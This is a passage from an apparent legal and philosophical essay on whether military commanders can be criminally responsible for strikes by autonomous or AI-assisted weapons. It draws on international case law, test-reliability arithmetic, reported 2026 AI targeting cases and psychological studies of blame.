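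Under the doctrine, therefore, a commander who cannot explain a neural network is no worse placed than one who cannot explain a sergeant's mind. But outward signs of trouble are less familiar in a machine than in a person. Officers have dealt with people all their lives and need no specialist to tell them that a drunk, angry soldier with a rifle is dangerous. In a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks describes a weapon that circles over the battlefield and adds to its own library of targets from radar images. It may learn the wrong thing from an enemy's ruses, or misclassify an object that the enemy has altered to fool it, and a commander watching it might notice nothing odd until it fired.

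An army can put a weapon's software through 300 trials and record every result to find out how often the weapon would shoot a civilian by mistake. It can't do that with a recruit, so in principle commanders could know a weapon's failure rate much better than any soldier's.

### What ignorance excuses

Buchan and Tsagourias read the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard as requiring commanders to look for information. In their view, a lack of technical expertise is no excuse. They cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, which rejects any excuse based on a "willful or negligent failure to acquire an understanding" of such operations. They say commanders must also question what a weapon reports before acting on it, to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own doubts. They add that a commander who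 simply acts on the output has in effect given up the role of commander.

A superior can receive notice from many sources, such as an exercise in which the weapon mistook a civilian network for a military one, engineers who found a defect in the software, or a newspaper or security company that published an account of erratic behaviour. The information need not be specific, and a court would consider it as a whole.

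Failing to install an update can also affect what a commander should have known. Suppose a commander has access to new software that distinguishes civilian networks from military ones more accurately, but does not install it, and the old version attacks a civilian network. Buchan and Tsagourias think it arguable that a reasonable commander should have known that keeping the old version made such an attack more likely. Letting every update install automatically does not protect commanders either, because an update may make the weapon less compliant with the laws of war. They have to limit which updates they authorise in advance.

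The example of the missed update is the weakest of these. The existence of better software does not show that the old version is dangerous, because better software nearly always exists. A commander who skipped an update described as a minor improvement had much less warning than one who skipped an update that fixed a known confusion between hospitals and barracks.

Buchan and Tsagourias also accept several excuses. If a weapon reports its selected target to its commander and then attacks a civilian network, a court can infer that the commander knew, unless the reports were incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage, or the attack followed within nanoseconds. It may also be unreasonable to expect a commander to foresee how a highly autonomous weapon will respond to an environment new to it. A commander who examined the information carefully and reached a wrong but reasonable conclusion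 is not liable.

Together, these excuses could cover most of the weapons that worry people. The excuse that reports are unmanageable is the most open to abuse, because someone chose a system that produces them. An officer who knowingly accepts a weapon whose reports nobody can read resembles a camp commander who tells staff not to bother headquarters with news about prisoners. Under the 2009 reading of Article 28, accepting such a weapon could itself be the negligence.

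### When the harm comes before the warning

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, are more doubtful that commanders will have any notice. Their paper mainly proposes that governments inform a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon, but it also examines why this step is still needed despite command responsibility. Because time passes between the authorisation and the attack, a commander can disclaim knowledge of what the system did in between. A system operating at machine speed may also produce no information that would put anyone on notice before the harm occurs.

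Malik and colleagues think that a commander's knowledge of a system's documented capabilities would not meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's knowledge requirement for command responsibility. They cite the Blaškić appeal, in which the judges said that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. They accept that the Rome Statute sets a broader standard, so a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could still argue that a commander who knew the system's capabilities should have known what it would do, but Blaškić would not support that argument.

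They are right that a weapon's ability to cause harm does not by itself put a superior on notice. Every rifle can kill a civilian, but an officer who issues rifles does not thereby have notice of murder. The Strugar appeal, however, set the threshold between a risk "however low" and certainty, at a risk alarming enough to justify further inquiry. An exercise in which the drone attacked two tractors is evidence of how it actually behaves. Speed removes only the warnings that would have come after launch, and Buchan and Tsagourias rely mostly on earlier sources, such as exercises, defect reports and previous strikes. If there were no such warnings, a duty to inquire helps only if an inquiry would have found something.

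Nobody is usually criminally liable for a system's first malfunction. Jenks imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one under the same commander. The pilot and the software each misidentify a school as an enemy command post and attack it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the software's error, nobody is criminally liable for that first strike, just as nobody need be liable for the pilot's honest mistake. The commander, knowing what happened, then sends both out again, and they again attack the wrong buildings. This time the commander may be liable, because he or she could have foreseen the error and failed to step in.

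The order of events is only a rough guide to what a superior could have foreseen, though. Even a first strike is foreseeable if the same error appeared in an exercise. If the software misread the first school because of snow on the roof, and engineers fixed that, a midsummer mistake with a different cause may be unforeseeable.

Often nobody will find out why the software failed. The better view is that an unexplained error gives a commander a wider warning than an explained one, although the commander might argue that it gives no warning of any particular kind of future error. Without knowing the cause, the commander cannot tell which conditions are safe. If snow were known to have caused the mistake, for example, the commander could keep flying in summer.

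Jenks doubts that commanders can be well informed even before anything goes wrong. The advisory board that drafted the US Defense Department's principles on AI explained that commanders would answer for "voluntary, intentional and informed" decisions. But an army may want a weapon to be somewhat unpredictable, because that makes it harder for the enemy to counter. Developers also set the system's tolerance for risk before any commander receives it, and the commander in the field might have chosen differently. Jenks therefore questions whether it is fair to apply the usual doctrine to that commander. The developers could partly answer this objection by telling the commander what they had assumed and how often the weapon had failed.

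### What test results can tell a commander

Suppose the army tests the drone 300 times against a mixture of vehicles, and it never attacks a civilian one. At 95 per cent confidence, the commander can rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent. If the drone's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 tests without an error is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent.

If the commander uses the drone in 400 engagements, the chance that it wrongly hits civilians at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^400.

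| True error rate | Chance of passing 300 tests without an error | Chance of at least one wrongful strike in 400 engagements | Average number of wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 98% | 4 |
| 1 in 500 | 55% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 86% | 18% | 0.2 |

Any of the three weapons could have produced the same error-free test report. The report is still some evidence of reliability, since the best weapon in the table is about 17 times as likely as the worst to pass. But the army would need about 6,000 tests without an error to rule out error rates above 1 in 2,000 with the same confidence.

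These figures also make the weapon look more reliable than it is, because they rest on the assumptions that the tests resembled the battlefield and that errors are independent of each other. If the tests included no farm machinery, 300 successes are almost no evidence of how the weapon will perform on a country road at harvest time. And once engineers have updated the software, the old results apply to a version the army no longer uses.

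A wrongful strike early in the campaign is strong evidence that the commander has one of the worse weapons, even before anyone has worked out what went wrong. The worst weapon in the table has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful strike in its first 100 engagements, compared with 5 per cent for the best.

#### Which figures count as notice

No court has said what error rate puts a commander on notice. After 300 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 1 per cent is still possible. That possibility should not count as notice by itself, because it reflects how little testing the army has done rather than any evidence that the weapon fails that often. Under Čelebići, such a gap in the commander's information is not notice. Under Article 28, as the pre-trial judges read it in 2009, a prosecutor could argue that a diligent commander would have asked for more tests, but would still have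 to show that more tests were possible and would probably have revealed the problem.

If the army's testers recorded four attacks on civilian vehicles in 400 trials, the commander has information about this particular weapon, much like a report that certain soldiers are violent. The risk also depends on the number of planned missions. At the measured failure rate, the commander faces about a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful strike if the drone flies two missions, and can expect about four such strikes if it flies 400.

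A single threshold for all weapons would make little sense, because the legal test is whether the information justified further inquiry. An error rate of 1 in 500 might justify very little inquiry if the drone targets ships in an otherwise empty sea. The same rate over a road that farmers use every morning should lead a commander to find out which vehicles the drone misidentifies and whether it could fly at night instead.

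### Why notice of error is not notice of crime

Even a 98 per cent chance of a wrongful strike over the whole campaign does not show that the commander knew of a crime, although a prosecutor might argue that it is close to the virtual certainty that the Rome Statute requires. The war crime of attacking civilians consists in directing a particular attack at them, and in each engagement the commander has good reason to think that the drone will hit an armoured vehicle. A general who orders 400 artillery missions can also be almost certain that some shells will go astray without knowing of a crime.

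The information must also point to the crime charged. A report of beatings does not by itself put a superior on notice of torture. Similarly, reports that a drone confuses tractors with tanks put a superior on notice of accidents, which are not war crimes.

Buchan and Tsagourias overlook this difficulty when they say that a commander who learns of a defect "should have known" that crimes had occurred or were about to. Their conclusion follows only because they treat the machine's outward act as a crime in itself. On the ordinary view, a commander who knows of an error has notice of a crime only if a person's conduct makes the error criminal, as an operator's might if he read the reports and still launched the drone over a road full of tractors.

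A lesser offence based on civilian deaths, like the one adapted from German law, would avoid this problem. The commander would only need notice that the weapon might kill civilians by mistake, and test results and earlier failures are good sources of that notice.

### Commanders who approve AI-generated target lists

Many military AI systems in use today propose targets for a person to approve. This is legally simpler than the drone case, because the officer who approves the strike makes the decision and no one needs to treat the software as a subordinate. But the officer still has to rely on software they cannot inspect, and often has to decide quickly.

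In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) reports that senior US officials said they relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Nobody has published an error rate for these strikes. An error rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean that six or seven of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target, and a rate of 1 per cent would mean 130. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

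#### Ninety seconds to decide

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical decision of this kind. At 2.47 am, a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's model to strike one of seven targets on a list. A team the commander has never met has spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's advice.

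If a score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance of being right, and all seven targets have that score, then each has a 6 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is about 35 per cent. The commander can work this out without knowing how the model works. But the commander also needs to know whether recommendations scored at 0.94 have been right 94 per cent of the time, and only the people who keep the strike records can provide that information.

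Nobody can audit a model in ninety seconds, so the checks that The Cove proposes are mostly about where the recommendation came from. The operator would read out the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and a second person would have to approve riskier strikes. These demands are reasonable because a commander can meet them without technical training. They also move much of the responsibility to whoever decides how fast approvals must be, since that person has more time to think.

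The dispute over Israel's Lavender system shows that an officer's reason to check a system's output depends little on the exact error rate. The Israeli military calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejects the published figures as baseless. The Cove argues that an army needs a settled procedure whether the error rate was 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700. Even with a 1 per cent error rate and 3,700 names, the list would include 37 people by mistake. An officer who knew this would have reason to check individual names, but not to suspect a colleague of a crime.

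#### Whether questioning the output is enough

To meet the duty to question a system's output, a commander needs something to compare it with. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on large language models could remove that means of comparison. Such an agent decides which sensors to consult, reconciles conflicting data and chooses what to report. If a radar shows a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera shows one at 38, the agent may conclude that they are the same vehicle and show the commander a single truck. Davidovic concludes that human approval at the end of this process has little substance, although it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents.

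If that is right, a commander who carefully checks the single truck may find nothing wrong with it, because the doubtful step happened earlier. The commander could still insist on seeing the raw data for a sample of recommendations, and should be slow to rely on a system that cannot provide it.

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson uses the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. The program estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played its 37th move in the second game. Experts watching thought the move was a mistake, but it was later seen as decisive. Military software may likewise recommend plans that look wasteful or dangerous but turn out to be brilliant. A commander who rejects such a plan can defend the decision by accepted military standards but may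 lose the advantage the software was supposed to bring.

It is hard for a superior to judge an opaque system's proposal for where to send a brigade. A list of targets is much easier to judge, because someone can check whether a building is a school, and a recommendation to bomb it is no more credible for being surprising.

#### Barisha and Minab

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts that Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

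On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not show that the people inside were fighters. The commander needed to know what a detection meant, which requires a short briefing but no knowledge of how neural networks work.

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war is better documented, but AI's role in it is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was probably to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a United Nations mission's count of 157 deaths. The Pentagon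 had not published its inquiry by late October.

The evidence about warnings is clearer. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in targeting databases that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency" and approved strikes that included the one on the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff used to develop targets. If this is accurate, the commanders had information that called for further inquiry, and they could have acted on it by checking the date of the intelligence, without understanding any software.

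The warning was still about error. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, a breach of the laws of war but not in itself a war crime. The UN mission went further, citing grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. To convict an officer, a prosecutor would need to show at least that the officer realised the building might be civilian and approved the strike anyway. Even that would not be enough on the strict reading of the Rome Statute.

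Other information never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not communicate with one another. The Yugoslavia tribunal counted an unread report as notice if it was available to the superior. A note in a system that the commander's software could not reach was hardly available, although the officials who left the systems unconnected may bear some responsibility.

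According to Cohen's sources, US Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about the first failure, while other commanders, who should have been warned, were still launching strikes on Iran. A standard review of the intelligence had not begun by early July. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and took longer because the failures went back years. Unless they had read the interviews, commanders who repeated the mistake in June could plausibly say that nobody had passed on the lessons of February.

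## Whether a superior deserves blame for acts nobody foresaw

If nobody told a commander about a weapon's earlier mistakes, the commander has a good defense against the charge of ignoring them. More often, a superior could have learned something but did not, and civilians then died in a way the superior never imagined. Lawyers debated whether it is fair to punish such a superior long before autonomous weapons existed. The answer depends largely on what a convicted superior is guilty of.

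### The crime or the neglect

The oldest rules were severe. In 1439, Charles VII of France ordered that a captain should answer for an offence by his men "as if he had committed it himself". After the Second World War, Canadian, French and British rules treated a superior who failed to act as a kind of accomplice. The tribunal that tried Admiral Toyoda instead reasoned that a commander failed in "his duty as a commander" if he let atrocities continue when he knew of them or could have learned of them with ordinary diligence.

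The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) reviewed this history in its 2005 judgment on Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army commander charged as a superior with murders at Grabovica and Uzdol in 1993. The trial judges concluded that the post-war courts had disagreed about the nature of command responsibility and that the First Additional Protocol did not settle the matter. The tribunal's own earlier rulings were also ambiguous. In the 2001 Kordić judgment, the ICTY quoted its appeals judges as holding that a commander may be liable "in respect of the acts of his subordinates" but "would be tried for failure to act".

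In paragraph 54 of the Halilović judgment, the judges held that command responsibility is "responsibility for an omission". International law requires superiors to prevent and punish crimes, and a superior who does neither is to blame for that failure. The usual phrase "for the acts of his subordinates" means that the commander must answer for the failure because of those acts, but does not share the subordinates' guilt. A court must still weigh the failure against the crimes, so graver crimes increase the commander's responsibility.

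The judges never had to apply this formula in sentencing, because they acquitted Halilović (ICTY, *Judgement in the Case The Prosecutor v. Sefer Halilović*, 2005). Meloni (2007) explains that the choice can greatly affect the penalty, since a court that punishes only the omission convicts the superior of something less than a war crime or genocide. Her example is Naser Orić, who received two years in prison when the prosecutor had asked for 18. The appeals judges later acquitted him.

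The Halilović formula is a compromise that leaves part of the problem unsolved. Suppose the commanders of two prison camps each receive the same vague note about rough guards and ignore it. In one camp the guards go on beating prisoners, and in the other they kill forty. The formula makes the second commander far more responsible than the first. This is defensible if the commander's duty exists to protect the prisoners, because the second failure had much worse consequences. But the two commanders did exactly the same thing, and only their guards acted differently.

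### Liability that exceeds fault

Mirjan Damaška, a scholar of comparative law, made the best-known case against the doctrine in a 2001 article on its "shadow side". *Exploring justice in extreme cases* (Robinson, 2020) quotes his central complaint, that the law has turned "a negligent omission" into a deliberate crime of the gravest kind. Superiors receive the same stigma as the people who meant to commit the crimes, even if the superiors never approved of those crimes. Damaška thought it inappropriate to associate officials with murderers and rapists merely because they negligently failed to realise what their subordinates were about to do.

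Genocide is the hardest case because it requires the intent to destroy a group, yet under the Rome Statute a military commander can be liable for genocide by subordinates without sharing that intent or even knowing of it. Kai Ambos, a German scholar of criminal law, called this a "stunning contradiction".

Damaška objects to both the punishment and the name of the offence. Judges can address the punishment by giving a negligent superior a lighter sentence, but this does not address the name, because a commander who receives a light sentence for genocide has still been convicted of genocide.

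### Robinson's defence of punishing ignorance

Robinson takes this objection seriously but thinks the doctrine can survive it. He tries to show that a commander who did not know of the crimes because of gross neglect deserves to be convicted as a party to them. He does not rely on the argument that punishing commanders saves lives.

Robinson starts with negligence itself. Some theorists hold that people are blameworthy only for risks they are aware of, so a person who never thought of a danger has no guilty state of mind. Robinson replies that criminal negligence is much narrower than ordinary carelessness. It requires an activity with obvious dangers to others and conduct that falls far below the proper standard. A railway worker who plays cards and forgets an approaching train is criminally negligent, but one who has a momentary lapse while trying to do the job properly is not. As the philosopher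 Antony Duff puts it, what people notice reflects what they care about, so a failure to notice can show utter indifference.

Robinson also argues that critics judge superiors by the wrong standard. Criminal law distinguishes between principals, who commit a crime, and accessories, who help or encourage them. An accessory does not have to share the principal's state of mind. The Rwanda tribunal held in the Akayesu case that an accomplice to genocide need not personally intend to destroy the group. If a superior is an accessory, a conviction means that the superior culpably made murder or rape easier, not that the superior is a murderer or a rapist.

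This answers only part of the genocide objection. Someone who supplies weapons for a massacre can be liable without sharing the killers' purpose, but ordinarily must know about the crime. A negligent commander does not know about it, so Robinson has to show that not knowing can be as bad as knowing.

Robinson compares two commanders. Commander A sets up a proper reporting system, learns from it of a strong risk of crimes, and takes the risk in the hope that nothing will happen. Commander B cares so little about civilians that she never sets up a system, and so never hears of the risk. The usual view is that A is worse, because A knew. Robinson thinks that B has shown more contempt for the people she was supposed to protect, and that she should not benefit from ignorance she created.

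He adds that armies are exceptionally dangerous organisations. They arm people, train them to overcome their inhibitions against killing, and teach them loyalty to the group. Even well-trained armies have often committed serious crimes. Whoever runs such an organisation has a duty to watch it because these dangers are well known.

For the same reason, Robinson prefers the International Criminal Court's "should have known" standard to the Yugoslavia tribunal's requirement that the superior had information in their possession. He compares the tribunal's test to a rule that punishes pilots who ignore a warning light but acquits pilots who never switch the warning system on. He thinks the test can also be too harsh, because it treats a commander as having notice of a report on their desk even if the fighting left no time to read it.

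The comparison of A and B is persuasive, but B is an extreme case. A third commander might set up a reporting system in the first week, then let it decay as staff officers are killed or transferred and not replaced. This commander is careless rather than contemptuous, and is much harder to judge as bad as A. Robinson can answer that such a lapse may not be gross enough to count as criminal negligence. He concedes in a footnote that the doctrine would be somewhat harder to justify if international courts did not insist on gross neglect. The judges who sent Bemba to trial in 2009 wrote only of "a form of negligence", so Robinson's answer depends largely on how later courts read that phrase.

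Robinson is less convincing about stigma. He points out that a conviction as a superior expresses something more indirect than a conviction for ordering a crime. Lawyers will understand the difference, but the public may not when it hears that a court has convicted a general of murder and rape. That part of Damaška's objection concerns how people react, so an argument about the structure of criminal law cannot refute it.

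### A failure that comes after the crime

If a superior is a party to the subordinates' crimes, the superior's failure should have contributed to them. This is easy to imagine when a commander fails to prevent a crime. But suppose a soldier shoots a prisoner on Monday, and the commander learns of it on Tuesday and does nothing. The commander's failure to act on Tuesday cannot have caused the shooting on Monday.

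A superior's failure to punish a crime cannot have caused that crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal avoided this problem by not requiring causation, but that is harder under the Rome Statute, which says the crimes must be "a result" of the superior's failure to exercise control properly. Buchan and Tsagourias take the problem as a sign that command responsibility punishes neglect of duty, since failing to punish is wrong whether or not it causes anything. Robinson instead thinks that the tribunal was wrong to give up causation, and that a superior's failure must at least have raised the risk of the crimes. On his view, a commander who failed to punish a shooting on Monday could be a party to a second shooting on Friday, if impunity encouraged it, but never to the first. Prosecutors would need a different kind of charge against a commander who covered up a crime that nobody repeated.

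Judges at the International Criminal Court have not agreed on how strong the causal link between a commander's failure and the crimes must be, even for a failure to prevent. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the trial judges in Bemba's case thought it was enough if the crimes would not have happened without the commander's failure, though they did not treat this as the only possible test. One of them, Judge Steiner, would have accepted a "high probability" that proper action would have prevented the crimes. On appeal, Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison saw no need for a causal link.

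The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose that badly supervised troops have a 60 per cent chance of killing prisoners and that good supervision would cut this to 30 per cent. The commander neglects to supervise them, and they kill prisoners. The neglect doubled the risk, which satisfies Robinson's test. But if supervision could prevent killings and never provoke them, the chance that it would have prevented these killings is (60 − 30) / 60, or one half. That is not a high probability, and it is nowhere near proof beyond reasonable doubt.

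Causation is often easier to prove with a machine. A commander who ignored reports about a drone could have prevented its strike by grounding it. Even if the risk on each flight was only 1 per cent, the strike would not have happened without the decision to fly. Causation is less clear if a careful commander would have sent a crewed aircraft instead, since the crew might have made the same mistake. A court would have to decide what the commander should have done before it could determine what difference the failure made.

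### Unpredictable and impossible to punish

Crootof, who proposed war torts as an alternative to criminal liability, thinks it is unjust to punish a commander for a weapon's acts when the commander could neither predict nor punish them.

The point about punishment is the weaker part of this objection, because the commander would still have a duty to prevent harm. Existing law already excuses a commander from imposing punishment when nobody could impose it. In a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the Čelebići trial judges said that international law "cannot oblige a superior to perform the impossible".

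The point about prediction is stronger, but an act can be unforeseen for different reasons. The commander in the drone case did not foresee the strike on this column, but had two reports of the same kind of mistake. In another army, the testers might have known that the software confused tractors with tanks and never told the commander. Or the fault might be one that no reasonable test would have revealed. Crootof's objection is sound if the fault was undiscoverable, and it also applies to a commander whose testers withheld what they knew. It has little force against a commander who had the reports.

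It also matters whether the harm that occurred was the harm that made the commander's conduct careless. Robinson holds commanders accountable for "the harms within the risk they culpably created". Suppose the commander ignores the reports about tractors, and the drone then hits a school because of an undetectable fault in its navigation, killing children. The flight should not have taken place, but the commander was careless because they ignored a danger to people on tractors. To blame them for the deaths at the school would be to blame them for bad luck, though an army could still discipline them for ignoring the reports.

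#### Whether Robinson's defence covers machines

Robinson's argument is about human troops and does not transfer easily to autonomous weapons, because an accessory needs a principal. If the drone cannot commit a crime and the operator is innocent, there is no crime to which the commander can be an accessory. The best available reply to Damaška therefore cannot be used in the cases that worry people most. The Halilović judgment's view that the superior is responsible for an omission is easier to adapt, although those judges also had in mind a failure to deal with subordinates' crimes.

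Some of the dangers Robinson describes are also peculiar to people, since a drone does not seek revenge or dehumanise the enemy. But a drone is still a lethal device that its owner has released among people who cannot protect themselves from it. That justifies a strict duty of care, though it does not justify convicting the superior of the underlying crime. A separate offence of failing to supervise a weapon would fit the fault better, although Robinson objects to such offences for human troops because they understate the harm a superior has helped to cause.

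#### Blame for the decision to deploy

The usual reply to Crootof, which Buchan and Tsagourias share, is that the fault lies earlier, in the decision to launch the drone. Criminal law has long reasoned similarly elsewhere. Robinson mentions people who deliberately get drunk in preparation for a crime. They may lack the required state of mind when they commit it, but the law convicts them anyway because they are to blame for lacking it.

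A closer comparison is a driver who feels sleepy, keeps driving, falls asleep and hits a cyclist. The driver has no control while asleep, but is to blame for staying on the road. If a first, unexpected seizure had caused the loss of control instead, the driver would not be to blame. So a person who sets events in motion is to blame only if they also had a reason to hold back.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) describes an automated car factory that needs a human only to press a button. If production goes as planned, the person who pressed the button is responsible for the cars. But the robots might find a part missing and redesign the car around it instead of stopping. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the same person fully responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control, but he denies that the robots decided anything. The example shows why a human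 always starts the causal chain, but whether that human deserves blame depends on what they knew about the robots' tendency to change the design.

Oimann and Salatino (2025), writing in *AI and Ethics*, separate responsibility for using a machine from responsibility for what it then does. They think commanders can bear responsibility for the use. Responsibility for the machine's acts is harder to transfer to them, because a soldier who commits a crime bears part of the blame, and when a machine does the same thing, nobody seems to bear that part.

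They also report an answer from the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who argue that this reasoning uses the wrong baseline, namely that a death caused by a machine calls for as much blame as the same death caused by a person. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see no good reason to assume this, and they are right. If a landslide buries a family, nobody looks for the share of blame that a murderer would have borne. A commander should get as much blame as the decision to deploy deserves, even if the relatives of the dead would like more.

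### Losing control and giving it up

Yamashita lost control of much of his army because the Americans attacked it and cut its communications, which is why Murphy called the charge unjust in his dissent. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall is just as unable to stop it from attacking civilians, but no enemy took away that commander's control. Impossibility is therefore no defence to a charge about the launch, although it would be a defence to a charge of failing to stop the strike.

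Giving up control is not always wrong. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and a patrol may be out of radio contact for days. A ship's captain who has seconds to respond to incoming missiles in an empty sea is right to let the defences fire by themselves. Whether giving up control is wrong depends on how much danger it creates for civilians, whether the commander had good evidence about that danger, and whether a safer way to do the job was reasonably available.

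Suppose the commander switches off the drone's radio link because it could reveal the drone's position. This is a sensible decision over a desert where tests have shown the software to be reliable, and the commander deserves no blame if the drone then kills a traveller nobody could have expected there. The same decision is seriously blameworthy over a farm road at harvest time, with two reports about tractors on file and a crewed aircraft available. A commander who switches off the link on an untested drone merely to save staff from watching it is also blameworthy. That commander has no evidence about whether the drone is safe, and could easily have waited for some.

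An enemy may also jam the link to a drone after launch, cutting the commander off from it as Yamashita was cut off from many of his troops. The commander is still to blame if they never decided what the drone should do on losing contact, but not if the enemy defeated a reasonable precaution.

Sometimes someone else made the choice. A junior officer may receive a weapon that headquarters bought without a recall function, and an order to use it by nightfall. Robinson suggests that the law may need an exception for commanders who lack the capacity to meet the required standard. This might cover an officer who was never trained to understand the weapon. The people who chose the weapon and failed to provide training would then be to blame, but only if they had reason to see the danger.

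### Experiments on blame and responsibility

Philosophers' judgements about these cases may not match other people's. Oimann and Salatino reviewed psychological research to find out whether command responsibility for machines fits the way people assign and feel blame. People readily treat machines like people. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, gave their PackBot ground robots names and battlefield promotions, and some risked their lives to protect them.

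#### How outsiders judge the commander

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen ran the study most relevant to blame. They gave participants in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, and compared it with a version in which the pilot was human. In both versions, a commander had sent the pilot out.

According to Oimann and Salatino, Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both versions, while German and American participants held the commander significantly more responsible for sending the robot. But in all three countries, participants blamed the commander who sent a robot significantly less than they blamed the human pilot in the other version. Participants were also quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible, an idea many philosophers regard as absurd.

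Oimann and Salatino conclude that some of the human pilot's responsibility does not pass to the commander when a robot takes the pilot's place. A simpler possible explanation is that participants assigned the pilot's share to the robot. Oimann and Salatino also point out that the study did not distinguish between responsibility for the deaths and responsibility for deploying the weapon. A German participant who blamed the commander more for sending a robot might have thought it was reckless to send one at all. The review gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much they would matter to a jury or a court-martial panel.

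The bombing in Sparrow's story is also not a mistake, so the story is a poor test of whether a commander deserves blame for unforeseen accidents. People might judge the commander differently if the weapon had mistaken a tractor for a tank.

#### What commanders feel

Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied the commander's own experience in experiments that measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their consequences. People tend to perceive the interval between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so researchers can use participants' estimates of the interval as an indirect measure of agency. This avoids a weakness of direct questions, which people may answer to make themselves look good.

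In a 2018 study, volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and commanders had a weaker one when they ordered a shock than when they delivered it themselves. Both felt less responsible, so responsibility did not simply pass from the person who obeyed to the person who gave the order.

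A 2021 study used a similar procedure and recorded brain activity. Among participants who were free to decide, those who carried out the act themselves showed more activity in regions associated with empathy than those who left it to someone else. Commanders reported feeling more responsible after ordering a robot than after ordering a person.

That last result is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders to take responsibility for machines, but it comes from direct questions, not from the indirect measure. Oimann and Salatino cite other research in which difficult moral decisions strengthened the sense of agency and working with an autonomous system did not appear to weaken it. They still warn that a commander of machines might feel the same loss of agency as a commander of people. Their worry is reasonable, though mostly an inference from experiments with human subordinates.

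The shock experiments also concern harm that the commander intends, and a volunteer who orders a shock knows what will follow. The experiments cannot show how the drone's commander, who expected it to destroy armoured vehicles, would feel about an accident.

#### Feelings, desert and deterrence

Oimann and Salatino conclude that command responsibility for machines is plausible in theory, and that its practical use raises serious concerns but not enough to rule it out. A commander of people may also feel little responsibility for what subordinates do, but the law still holds that commander responsible. They add that lawyers and philosophers should consider the evidence, because a rule that departs too far from how people think may not work.

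Studies of whether commanders feel responsible cannot settle whether they deserve blame, because how guilty a commander feels may not match what the commander did. Public opinion is no better a guide, since a majority can be unfair. Oimann and Salatino observe that the controversy over Yamashita was about whether he had the control and knowledge that blame requires, not whether he felt responsible.

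The studies provide even less evidence about deterrence. To show that the threat of prosecution makes commanders more careful, researchers would have to vary the threat and observe whether commanders ask for more tests or cancel more missions. None of the experiments in the review, as Oimann and Salatino describe them, did this. The finding that people feel less agency when they give orders might mean that commanders need the threat more than other people do, or that the threat will affect them less.

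A better argument for deterrence is that the threat of punishment can make people more attentive. Robinson borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, about a man who gazes at his girlfriend while driving. The threat of punishment can remind him to watch the road next time, and it could likewise remind a commander to read the reports about tractors. But it cannot help anyone avoid a danger that no amount of attention would have revealed, so deterrence gives no reason to punish commanders for undiscoverable faults.

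Oimann and Salatino see a risk that treating machines as subordinates will make the problem worse. If people are willing to blame a machine, superiors may delegate more to machines to escape blame. Blaming the machine should not work as a legal defense, because command responsibility punishes the superior and nobody can put the machine on trial. It is more likely to persuade the public, a reviewing general, or the officers of a court-martial panel, who do not have to explain their verdicts.

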